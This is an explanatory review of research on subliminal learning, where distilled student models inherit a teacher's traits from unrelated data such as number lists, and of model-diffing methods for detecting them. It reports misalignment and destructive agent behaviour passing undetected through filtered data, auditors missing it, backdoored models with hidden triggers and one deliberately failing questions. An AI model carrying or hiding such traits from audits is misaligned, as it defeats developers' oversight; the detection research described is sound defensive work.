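# Whether model diffing can detect traits passed on through distillation data

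## How can training data pass on a trait it never mentions?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers often train a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing model, the teacher, by training it on text the teacher wrote. This is called distillation, and Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, count it among the most widely used techniques in language-model development. Subliminal learning is a side effect of distillation in which the student acquires a trait of the teacher, such as a preference for owls or a tendency to give harmful answers, from data unrelated in meaning to the trait.

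Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues first described the effect in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The finding matters for safety because developers who want to keep a bad disposition out of a new model usually inspect the training data, and here the data look harmless. They could instead inspect the trained model using model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models, usually one model before and after some training. Several research groups have applied it to student models trained on such data, with partly conflicting results. Detection is harder when nobody has named the trait in advance.

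### The number experiment

The teacher and the student both derive from the same starting model. Experimenters make the teacher by giving this model a trait. The simplest way is to use a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical wording, "You love cats. You think about cats all the time," followed by a request to imbue every answer with that love. Experimenters can also fine-tune the teacher, which means training it a little further on examples of the trait, or push its internal state in a chosen direction while it writes, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes.

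The teacher then receives a few numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550, and a request to continue the list with more random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reused the original code, drew 30,000 replies from each teacher and kept 10,000 after filtering. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model, called the student, on those lists. The student never saw the prompt about the animal.

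The researchers asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted how often the teacher's animal came up. They also trained a control student in the same way on numbers from a model without the trait. The control matters because training on thousands of number lists can by itself change a model's answers to unrelated questions.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, by Cloud and colleagues, students of a teacher model that favoured owls named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the starting model did. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

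The same procedure passed on misalignment, a disposition to act against the interests of users or of people in general. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher to misbehave across many topics and removed numbers with negative associations from its output, but the students still became misaligned. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, add that the misalignment also passed through computer code and through chain-of-thought traces, in which a model writes out its reasoning. Because misalignment can't be measured by counting a word, in their own experiments Askin and colleagues had a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish would not count.

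Animal preferences also passed through code and reasoning traces, though Gisler and colleagues point out that the strength varied considerably between traits. Later studies found the same variation when students were trained on numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, while students of an owl-loving teacher named the owl in only 9%. When van der Weijden and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher a fondness for Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any trait.

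Published results on Llama 3.1 conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got close to 100% preference for the target animal from the 8-billion-parameter version. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many number lists and tuned the training settings for each combination of model and teacher, which may explain the difference. Several groups have reproduced the effect, but a student does not always pick up its teacher's trait, so a diffing method that finds no trait in a student may be correct.

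### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In each gradient step of training, an algorithm computes how each weight would have to change to reduce the error on some examples, then changes all the weights slightly in that direction. The theorem shows that if a student starts from the same weights its teacher started from, one sufficiently small gradient step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst sideways, whatever the output is about.

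Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the argument in a few symbols. Let θ₀ stand for the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ for the teacher's weights, so that Δ is the displacement that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes a little, measured at θ₀. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by

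δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive step size. Whether δ points towards the teacher depends on the sign of its inner product with Δ, which is

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The derivation reduces the alignment between the student's and teacher's updates to a squared length, which cannot be negative. It doesn't depend on the subject of the outputs, so lists of numbers can pass on a liking for owls just as essays about owls could. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar non-negative alignment in a different way, also assuming a single training step and a shared initialization.

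Despite the guarantee, the student learns almost nothing about the trait if the teacher's displacement barely changes the outputs, because JΔ is then close to zero. Zhang and Chen produced this case with small image classifiers. They trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing, made a teacher by training it to confuse trousers with sandals, and then trained a student to match the teacher on digits only. A narrow fully connected student picked up about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion, while convolutional students, which process an image patch by patch, picked up almost none.

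The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed from the starting model's. A teacher given only a system prompt still has the starting weights, so Δ is zero and the formula gives no prediction for it. Most of the animal experiments use prompted teachers, so they need another explanation. The leading candidate treats the prompt as a shift in the model's internal state.

The proof also applies only to the first step of training, which starts at θ₀. After that step, the student's weights and J have both changed. Training with the settings of van der Weijden and colleagues takes roughly 450 steps (10,000 examples in batches of 66, over three passes). Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many steps in a network small enough to examine at every step. The network had ten outputs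 for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same random weights, saw only images of noise, and learned to match only the teacher's three spare outputs. Over 100 runs, it still reached an average accuracy of 55% on real digits, where guessing gives about 10%.

On 78% of the steps, the update that helped the student match the spare outputs also helped it read digits, although the two directions were almost at right angles (their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction). Kitkana and Arora then subtracted the helpful component from each update. Digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. So in this network, a very faint bias that persists over many steps accounts for nearly all of the effect. This result comes from a toy network and does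 not extend the theorem beyond the local case. Zhang and Chen also found that, in their own classifiers, transfer first grows and then declines as the teacher moves further from the shared start.

### Teachers and students with different starting models

The shared start matters in practice too. Xie and Hu (2026) report in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that Cloud and colleagues observed no subliminal learning when teacher and student came from different starting models. This is the best evidence that the number lists contain no ordinary hint about owls, because any capable model could learn from such a hint.

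Hadley and Gultepe suggest that accidental connections among a model's weights cause a prompt about owls to change the numbers it writes, and that a student can pick up the link to owls from those numbers only if its weights have the same connections. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the related reason that different models represent the same concept differently.

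Gisler and colleagues cite a 2025 blog post by Draganov and others that did find transfer between different models through natural-language text. But that text still contained associations with the trait after filtering, so the students may have learned from its content. For subliminal learning in the strict sense, a shared starting model is still close to a requirement. A company can easily meet it by using one version of a model to write training data for a sibling version.

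### Why inspecting the data fails

Neither a filter for forbidden words nor a human reader can find the trait in a list of three-digit numbers. Cloud and colleagues also asked language models to judge the data, or to work out the trait from many examples placed in their context. Hadley and Gultepe report that none of these methods identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each reply stops the trait from being passed on, so the signal cannot lie only in how often certain numbers appear.

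Statistical methods have not helped much either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with the trait from those generated by the control. It reached an AUC of 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The same numbers were common in both sets, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678.

Ordinary language can also pass on a trait. Gisler and colleagues asked teacher models with a favourite animal to paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes or software updates. A judge model discarded every paraphrase that was not almost perfectly faithful, and a second judge objected to only about 2% of those that remained. Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named the dolphin 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher, and the gap for the eagle was 11 points. The dolphin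 gap was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins and the paraphrases kept the insult.

A similar check failed on data from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a language-model auditor that searched 1,200 already filtered records from an agent that tended to take destructive actions. The auditor had recognised all five destructive cases in an earlier test, but it found only one record to remove. Transfer averaged 41.8% over three training runs after the removal, compared with 35.5% before. The increase probably means little, since results varied widely between runs.

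Askin and colleagues conclude from this that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. Testing the teacher or the student for bad behaviour requires some idea of which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues say the defences proposed before theirs all have the same limitation, because they require the developer to know which trait to block. The student's internals provide a different kind of evidence, because the data affected the student by changing its weights, and the weights can be measured.

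### What there is to compare

As a model processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. These vary with the text, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token.

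A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to shift the model's behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe built one for each of 55 animals by asking the model to talk about the animal, recording the activations at one layer, and subtracting the average over all 55. The "cat" vector therefore represents what sets cats apart from animals in general, and adding it makes the model behave as though cats were the topic.

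Most of the students in this literature come from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves an original weight matrix W₀ as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α sets the size of the change. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers in place of 16 million. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on this technique, which would limit how far the results carry over to other kinds of training.

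*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines model diffing as the search for differences between two models in their features, the concepts they represent internally, or in their circuits, the computations that connect those features. Researchers can compare weights by subtracting the starting model's from the student's. They can also compare activations by running both models on the same text and subtracting one model's residual-stream vector from the other's at the same layer and position. Subtraction makes sense because fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to their originals in weight space, according to earlier work cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The shared starting point that makes subliminal learning possible therefore also makes the student easy to compare with the model it came from.

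### Noticing, naming and attributing

Detecting a trait can mean noticing that something unusual changed, naming the trait, or showing that it came from the teacher. A method can do one of these and fail at the others.

Every round of training changes a model, so detecting an unusual change requires a baseline. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) provides one by comparing the suspect student with a population of students that carry no trait. Behaviour alone can sometimes show that something has happened to a student without showing what. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen students of animal-loving teachers gave a proper one-word answer to the preference questions only about half the time, compared with 99% for the control.

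Naming a trait means describing it without having had it on a list of suspected traits. The auditor in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* works without knowing the teacher or the trait. It placed the right word among its top five candidates for all 32 students, but for only 80% over a wider range of training strengths. Those traits were preferences for single words, and no single token corresponds in the same way to a tendency to deceive. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* found that students shift their internal representation of images towards the owl whether the teacher loves owls or hates them, so finding "owl" in a student doesn't show which attitude the trait involves.

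A feature found in a fine-tuned model may not come from the fine-tuning, a problem that *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among the challenges of model diffing. For example, GPT-4.1 nano, the starting model of Gisler and colleagues, already named the dolphin as its favourite animal in about 32% of answers before any fine-tuning. Even a difference that training did produce may come from the task, such as writing thousands of number lists, rather than from the teacher's disposition. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method always returns some direction in weight space and cannot show that the direction is a trait. They advise amplifying the direction in the model and checking whether behaviour changes or only competence. To tie the change to the teacher, an investigator also needs a control student with the same starting weights, trained on the same kind of data from a teacher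 that lacks the trait.

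## Which models should be compared?

Subtracting one model from another removes what they share and leaves their differences. A study of subliminal learning can compare any two of four related models: the starting model, the teacher, the student and a control student. The usual pair is the starting model and the student. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this setting as a base model and its fine-tune "with nothing else known". Other pairs give different results. Subtracting the teacher from the student, for example, largely removes an inherited trait because both models have it.

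### A worked example

Suppose three axes are enough to describe a model's average internal state. One axis stands for the trait, say a liking for cats. Another stands for the format of the training data, here the habit of writing lists of numbers. The last stands for everything else that changed when the teacher acquired its trait. With arbitrary numbers, the four models might sit at these points:

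- starting model: (0, 0, 0)
- teacher: (4, 0, 3)
- student: (3, 5, 0)
- control student: (0, 5, 0)

The student has learned the number format and most of the trait, while the control student has learned only the format. For each pair of models, the table gives the difference and the share of its squared length that comes from the trait.

| Comparison | Difference | Trait's share |
|---|---|---|
| Student minus teacher | (−1, 5, −3) | 3% |
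| Student minus starting model | (3, 5, 0) | 26% |
| Student minus control student | (3, 0, 0) | 100% |
| Teacher minus starting model | (4, 0, 3) | 64% |

The trait nearly cancels when the student is compared with the teacher, because both have it. The −1 is the part the student failed to pick up, and it would be zero if the student had inherited the whole trait. The remaining difference is mostly the number format and the changes in the teacher that the student did not inherit. A developer could use this comparison to find which of the teacher's properties failed to pass to the student, but it is a poor way to find one that did.

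Comparing the student with the starting model captures the whole trait, but most of the difference between them comes from the format of the training data. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mixture when they trained a crosscoder, a dictionary of concepts shared by two models, on a Qwen starting model and its cat-loving student. Among the entries that most affected behaviour, one responded to cats together with game scores, levels and numbers, and another responded to numbers alone. An investigator who didn't already suspect a preference for cats could reasonably conclude that the numbers were the main finding.

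Subtracting the control student removes the format, but only because both students learned it. If the student had also picked up some of the teacher's other changes and were at (3, 5, 1), the difference would be (3, 0, 1), and the investigator would still have to work out which part was the trait. Two training runs also never produce exactly the same version of a format, so subtraction leaves some of it behind as noise. Averaging over several control students reduces this noise.

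The control student is also the hardest of the four models to get. A developer who ran the distillation can train one, but someone who downloads the finished student usually lacks the prompts and training settings.

### Change and inheritance

A difference from the starting model is not by itself evidence of inheritance. In the worked example, if training on any number lists increased this model's preference for cats, the control student would also be at (3, 5, 0). The student would still differ from the starting model in the same way, even though it had inherited nothing.

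Bringing in the teacher as a third model gives evidence about inheritance. The investigator measures how far the student and the teacher have each moved from the starting model and checks whether they moved in a similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two shifts. In the example it is

cos = (3·4 + 5·0 + 0·3) / (√34 · 5) = 12 / 29.2 ≈ 0.41.

The trait is the only axis along which both models moved, so the numerator of the cosine comes entirely from the trait. The student's shift also includes the format, and the teacher's shift includes its other changes. These additions make both shifts longer, which lowers the cosine. Measuring the student's shift from the control student instead removes the format and raises the cosine to 12 / (3 · 5) = 0.8.

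A cosine of 0.41 would be far from chance in a real model. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The control student's cosine with the teacher is a better baseline than chance, because teacher and student can move the same way for reasons unrelated to inheritance. For example, if the teacher had itself been trained on number lists and sat at (4, 5, 3), the control student would have a cosine of 25 / (5 · 7.07) ≈ 0.71 with it, despite never having seen its outputs. In the experiments of Blank and colleagues, the control's cosine stayed at about 0.1.

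The student's trait may also differ somewhat from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students trained on number sequences often become more likely to name the teacher's trait or a related one. A student that shifts towards a related colour, for example, has still been influenced by its teacher, but its shift would match the teacher's less closely.

The same reasoning applies to behaviour. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered general instructions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters but stayed far below the teacher. A control student, trained on a neutral teacher's answers, stayed at the starting model's 26.6%. Comparing the first student only with its teacher would have shown a large deficit, and comparing it only with the starting model would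 have shown an improvement but not its cause. Because the control student did not improve, the first student's improvement probably came from its particular teacher.

### Has anyone compared a student directly with its teacher?

Three searches of arXiv and one of the wider web found no crosscoder trained on a student and its teacher in a subliminal-learning setting. The searches covered few blogs and forums, so they may have missed one there. Kassem and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the cat-loving student and the starting model.

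The closest published work, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), studies ordinary distillation for mathematical reasoning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores every token. Yu and colleagues trained each crosscoder on three models together: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher.

They needed the earlier student because a crosscoder trained only on the distilled student and the teacher could not identify anything as inherited. A crosscoder gives each of its entries, called latents, a separate decoder vector in each model, and the relative lengths of these vectors show how much the latent belongs to each model. An inherited concept would appear as shared, but so would the many concepts that both models had before distillation. With the earlier student included, an inherited latent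 should belong mostly to the teacher and the distilled student, and much less to the earlier student.

Yu and colleagues found no such latent. Two of their teachers were larger models, one with 42 latents that belonged mainly to it and the other with 30. On these latents, the student's average share of the decoder length was 0.19 both before and after distillation, and no latent's share changed by more than 0.015. The third teacher was a version of the student's starting model further trained with reinforcement learning, so it comes closest to the setup in subliminal learning. No latent belonged mainly to this teacher.

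The student had still learned from that teacher, by changing how often it used latents that both models already had. Decoder lengths can't show this, and neither can latent strengths, because a crosscoder computes one set of strengths for all its models. To measure the change, Yu and colleagues fed the same version of the student into both student inputs, first the student before distillation and then the student after it, while keeping the teacher's input fixed. Compared with the original student, the distilled student used a latent for the word "Wait" 35% less often, and the teacher used it 34% less often. A latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often in the distilled student and 52% more often in the teacher.

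If a liking for cats passes in the same way, the student would have the same cat latent as the starting model but use it more often or more strongly. A search for latents that exist in only one of the models would then miss the trait. This result is a reason to measure how strongly each model uses the latents they share. It is only weak evidence about how a hidden preference is stored, because none of these teachers had a hidden trait, and the student learned from scores on its own relevant work rather than by imitating unrelated text, as it does in subliminal learning.

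### Teachers that exist only as a prompt

A prompted teacher has the same weights as the starting model, so subtracting either one's weights from the student's gives the same difference. That difference contains both the trait and the format. The teacher's weight shift is zero, so its cosine similarity with the student's shift is undefined.

Activations still differ, because the prompt changes what the model computes. Blank and colleagues define the two shifts as averages over the same set of number requests x:

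teacher's shift = average of h_start(trait prompt + x) − h_start(neutral prompt + x)

student's shift = average of h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_start(neutral prompt + x)

Here h is the residual-stream vector of the model named in the subscript. The words of two different prompts do not line up position by position, so Blank and colleagues take the vectors at a marker that every input contains, the one that opens the model's answer.

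Comparing the student with a prompted teacher hides most of the trait if the prompt is in place, because the teacher's activations also carry the trait and most of it cancels out. Without the prompt, the teacher is the starting model, so an investigator who has the teacher's weights also has the starting model, even if nobody has labelled it as such.

### Teachers from another model family

If the teacher has a different architecture, researchers can't subtract its activations from the student's. For example, each residual-stream vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. Even two models of equal width would not use the same axis for the same concept if they were trained separately. Researchers can learn a translation between the two spaces, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does with a shared dictionary, but the result then depends on how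 good the translation is.

This case matters because traits may sometimes pass between model families. *Beyond Owls* found no transfer to a Nemotron student from a teacher built on a different starting model. The student counted letters with 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the Nemotron starting model. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect with far more data than usual. A Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, after never doing so in 1,000 answers before training. The Llama increase could still be an effect of training on number sequences in general. A Llama control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat preference,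 would measure that effect.

Even when the teacher comes from another model family, an investigator can still look for the trait by comparing the student with its starting model and its control student, because all three have the same architecture. Only the direct comparison with the teacher's shift becomes difficult.

### When the starting model is missing

Developers do not always release the exact checkpoint they trained a student from. Without it, nobody can compute the student's shift or train a properly matched control student.

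One substitute for the model that training started from is an earlier version of it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this on models trained to believe false facts, comparing them with the original pretrained model instead of the chat model that training started from. The difference then also contains everything the model learned in becoming a chat assistant. The traces of the false facts are fainter, but an AI agent that interprets the differences identifies the training about as well as it does when the chat model is used.

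The experimenters did not repeat this test with the cat-loving student. In the worked example, chat training would add a fourth axis. If the pretrained model were at −10 on that axis, the student's difference from it would be (3, 5, 0, 10), and the trait's share would fall from 26% to 7%. False facts may survive this dilution better than a preference learned from numbers, because the training documents state them repeatedly.

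Another option is to build a substitute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, begin with a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor. They run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and record its activations. Then they fine-tune the anchor until its own activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's, by minimising

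average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(anchor, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²,

where l runs over the layers. The fine-tuned anchor becomes the reference model. Finally, they run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The method relies on ordinary prompts almost never triggering the hidden behaviour, so that the reference learns how the suspect normally works without the hidden part. In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the behaviour, but their difference was still about six standard deviations above the average of 518 groups of prompts. The method also ranked the relevant prompts well above chance for seven other models with hidden triggers and for a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice questions. The signal was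 weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. Haselhorst and colleagues found that it also weakened considerably when the anchor came from another model family.

Haselhorst and colleagues mention distillation as one way a model could acquire hidden behaviour, but none of their twelve suspects was a student with an inherited trait. They also say that the method does not cover behaviour with no narrow trigger, because the reference would learn it along with everything else. An inherited preference may well lack a narrow trigger, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that the cat-loving student's activations carried signs of cats even on unrelated web text. If so, the reference in the worked example would move to (3, 5, 0) during matching, and its difference from the student would be zero.

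The matching step is also a form of distillation, with the suspect as the teacher. If the anchor and the suspect come from the same starting model, matching their activations on harmless prompts could pass on the trait, just as number lists do. The method therefore seems better suited to inherited traits that appear only in particular situations, such as giving harmful advice on one topic, than to general preferences.

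## Does the inherited trait form a direction in the student's activations?

Averaging is the simplest way to compare two models' activations. It works best if training has shifted the student in much the same direction whatever text it reads. One can write the activation difference at position t of a text x as

d(x, t) = v + e(x, t),

where v is a constant shift and e is a remainder that changes with the text and averages to zero. Averaging over n independent positions keeps v whole and shrinks the remainder by a factor of about √n. If v has length 1 and e has length 10, v is invisible at any single position, but after 10,000 positions only about 0.1 of the remainder is left. Real text converges more slowly, because neighbouring positions resemble each other.

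Suppose the student's liking for cats only makes it respond more strongly to questions about favourite animals. The trait then adds nothing to v on text about other subjects, so averaging over more of that text won't reveal it. Two studies from 2026 tested whether inherited traits behave like constant shifts and reached different conclusions.

### Evidence for a single vector

Blank and colleagues argue that one steering vector accounts for most of subliminal learning. Their v_teacher is the average shift that the trait prompt causes, and their v_student is the average shift that training causes. To follow the student during training, they use a measure called empirical activation similarity:

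EAS_n = cos(v_teacher, Δh_n),

where Δh_n is the student's average shift after n training steps. At the end of training, Δh_n is v_student. They average the cosine over all layers. In students trained on 10,000 number lists from prompted teachers, the similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps for every trait, while in control students it stayed at about 0.1.

Some of this similarity could come from whatever all trait prompts have in common, so Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over all traits from each vector. After this subtraction, a student's vector still closely matched its teacher's, and its cosine with the vectors of other traits was typically near zero. The student had therefore picked up something specific to its teacher's trait.

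A direction can match the teacher's and still have no influence on what the student says. To test for influence, Blank and colleagues added v_student to the activations of the untrained starting model, which then expressed the trait significantly more often. They also tried to undo training along this one direction in the student. If u is v_student scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h_new = h_student + (h_start · u − h_student · u) u.

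The student keeps everything it learned in other directions, but the component of its activations along u returns to the starting model's value. Resetting that component removed more than half of the trait-aligned behaviour. Blank and colleagues also found that, in Qwen, adding the vector did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, and removing it did not fully eliminate the preference.

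The experimenters knew which trait they were looking for, and they chose the layer that performed best on held-out data. Across their experiments, they took v_student from layers ranging from 8 to 30 and added it at different strengths. A developer looking for an unnamed trait has no behaviour to tune these choices against. The result shows that a useful direction exists somewhere in the model, but not that a fixed procedure would find it.

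They ran similar tests on the teacher. When they removed v_teacher from the prompted teacher's activations while it wrote its number lists, students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the trait. When they dropped the prompt and steered the starting model with v_teacher instead, students did acquire it. The pattern also held for training data made of code or paraphrases, and for several LoRA settings.

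The result is similar when the teacher acquires its trait through fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen on 400 questions and answers that expressed a love of cats, then used it as a teacher. Its student was less affected than the students of prompted teachers, naming the cat in 19.2% of answers after nine passes over the data. Adding v_student to the starting model reproduced 58% of that preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

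### Which traits pass through a vector

If students inherit a steering vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each animal, they measured how strongly v_teacher could push the untrained model towards naming it and how often a trained student named it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.752 in Qwen. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and no student learned those preferences. Steering worked for the peacock, but the student had learned no preference for it after two passes over the data. After ten passes, it had learned the preference at about the rate that steering predicted.

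Strong steering can make a model repeat an animal's name in answer to any question. Blank and colleagues therefore included questions such as "What's your least favorite animal?" when they repeated the test on Llama and OLMo models. They counted only steering strengths at which the model named the animal in fewer than 10% of its answers to these questions. Steering again predicted which preferences students would learn.

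If traits that a constant shift can't express rarely reach the student, then methods based on averaging should suit most of the traits that do. However, the evidence comes from one-word animal preferences, and a tendency to deceive may not follow the same rule.

In another experiment, Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, which represent no concept, and trained students on the resulting numbers. These students also learned their teachers' vectors, with a similarity above 0.5 within 1,000 steps, but they acquired no recognisable trait. An investigator who finds a large, steady, inherited shift in a student therefore still has to work out whether it corresponds to a disposition.

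The vector also helps explain why teacher and student need the same starting model. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own trait vector made it better at predicting text from a teacher with that trait when the teacher was the same model. But an OLMo model steered with its own vectors became worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen. In the full training experiment, Qwen2.5-7B students of a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B teacher named the cat in 67.7% of answers on average, up from 2.0%. For four other sizes of Qwen2.5 trained on the same numbers, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

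The account has limits even when the student and teacher start from the same weights. In small digit-reading networks like the one Kitkana and Arora studied, Blank and colleagues froze the weight matrices and let the student learn only a constant offset in each layer. Accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, so a constant shift cannot produce the effect in these networks. In language models, they saw preferences transfer only with low-rank training and an adaptive optimiser.

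### Evidence against a single vector

Hadley and Gultepe built 55 concept vectors and compared two kinds of student in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some students learned from a teacher with a system prompt about an animal. Others learned from a teacher steered with the animal's concept vector at layer 14 in Gemma and layer 21 in Llama.

They then ran each student and its starting model on 512 number lists from an unbiased model and averaged the activation difference over the answer positions. They compared this average with the concept vector at every layer. For students of steered teachers, similarity peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher had been steered. But similarity rose only slightly for students of prompted teachers, in the last layers, even though these students preferred cats at least as strongly.

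Hadley and Gultepe also checked which output tokens each average difference would make more likely. For students of steered teachers, the top tokens were plainly about the animal, such as "Cats" and "CAT" for a Gemma student. For students of prompted teachers, they were mostly unreadable. One Llama student's list began with "Question" and "ATEST". The clearest case was a Gemma student whose top tokens included "adorable", "foxes" and "fox", which are close to cats but would not lead an investigator straight to them. If this result generalizes, investigators who rely on averaged differences would miss many traits inherited from prompted teachers.

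A student might still have learned a single vector that doesn't resemble the concept vector. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe froze the starting model and trained only one vector, added at layer 14 or 21, to predict the teacher's numbers. This vector passed on the preference more strongly than full LoRA training did when the numbers came from steered teachers, but it passed on no reliable preference when they came from prompted teachers. They conclude that students imitate their teachers' activations in fine detail. A steered teacher is easy to imitate because one added vector causes every change, whereas a prompt alters the activations and attention patterns of all layers at once.

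They also tested their idea that accidental connections in the weights link an animal to its numbers. The alternative is a meaningful link, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Before creating the teacher and the student, they added random noise to the weights of the starting model:

W ← W + σ · std(W) · ε,

where ε contains independent standard normal numbers and σ was 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama. Teacher and student shared the same noisy weights. Noise should blur meaningful links and so weaken the transfer, but it should add accidental ones and so strengthen it. Over ten random seeds, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

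This result supports the view that accidental links carry much of the signal, although Hadley and Gultepe note that they tried only one version of the noise test and that it doesn't prove noise drives the effect in ordinary models. The result is also compatible with the steering-vector account, because the test concerns how the trait gets into the numbers and doesn't show what form it takes in the student. Blank and colleagues hold that a vector for "cat" has both meaningful effects on text about animals and accidental effects on numbers. Filtering leaves only the accidental effects in the data, but a student that learns the vector from them gets the meaningful effects as well.

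### Do the two studies conflict?

They agree about steered teachers, whose students learn the teacher's vector. They disagree about prompted teachers, but they measured different things in different models.

| | Blank and colleagues | Hadley and Gultepe |
|---|---|---|
| Main starting models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Trait vector | Effect of the trait prompt on number requests | One animal minus the average of 55 animals |
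| Where they measured the student's shift | Start of the answer, or all prompt tokens | Tokens of the answer |
| Number lists per student | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| LoRA scale α at rank 8 | 32 | 8 |

The definition of the trait vector could account for much of the disagreement. A prompt about loving cats does more than bring cats to mind. It also gives the model a persona and a strong emotion, and prompts about other animals do the same. Suppose the prompt moves the model by 8 units along an axis common to all animal-loving prompts and by 2 units along an axis specific to cats. A student that inherits the whole shift, (8, 2), has a cosine of 1 with the prompt's effect. The concept vector lacks the common part, because subtracting the average over 55 animals removes it, so it points along (0, 1). The student's cosine with it is only

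2 / √(8² + 2²) ≈ 0.24.

The same student would pass one test and have a weak result on the other. The common part would also dominate a list of top tokens, which could make the list hard to read.

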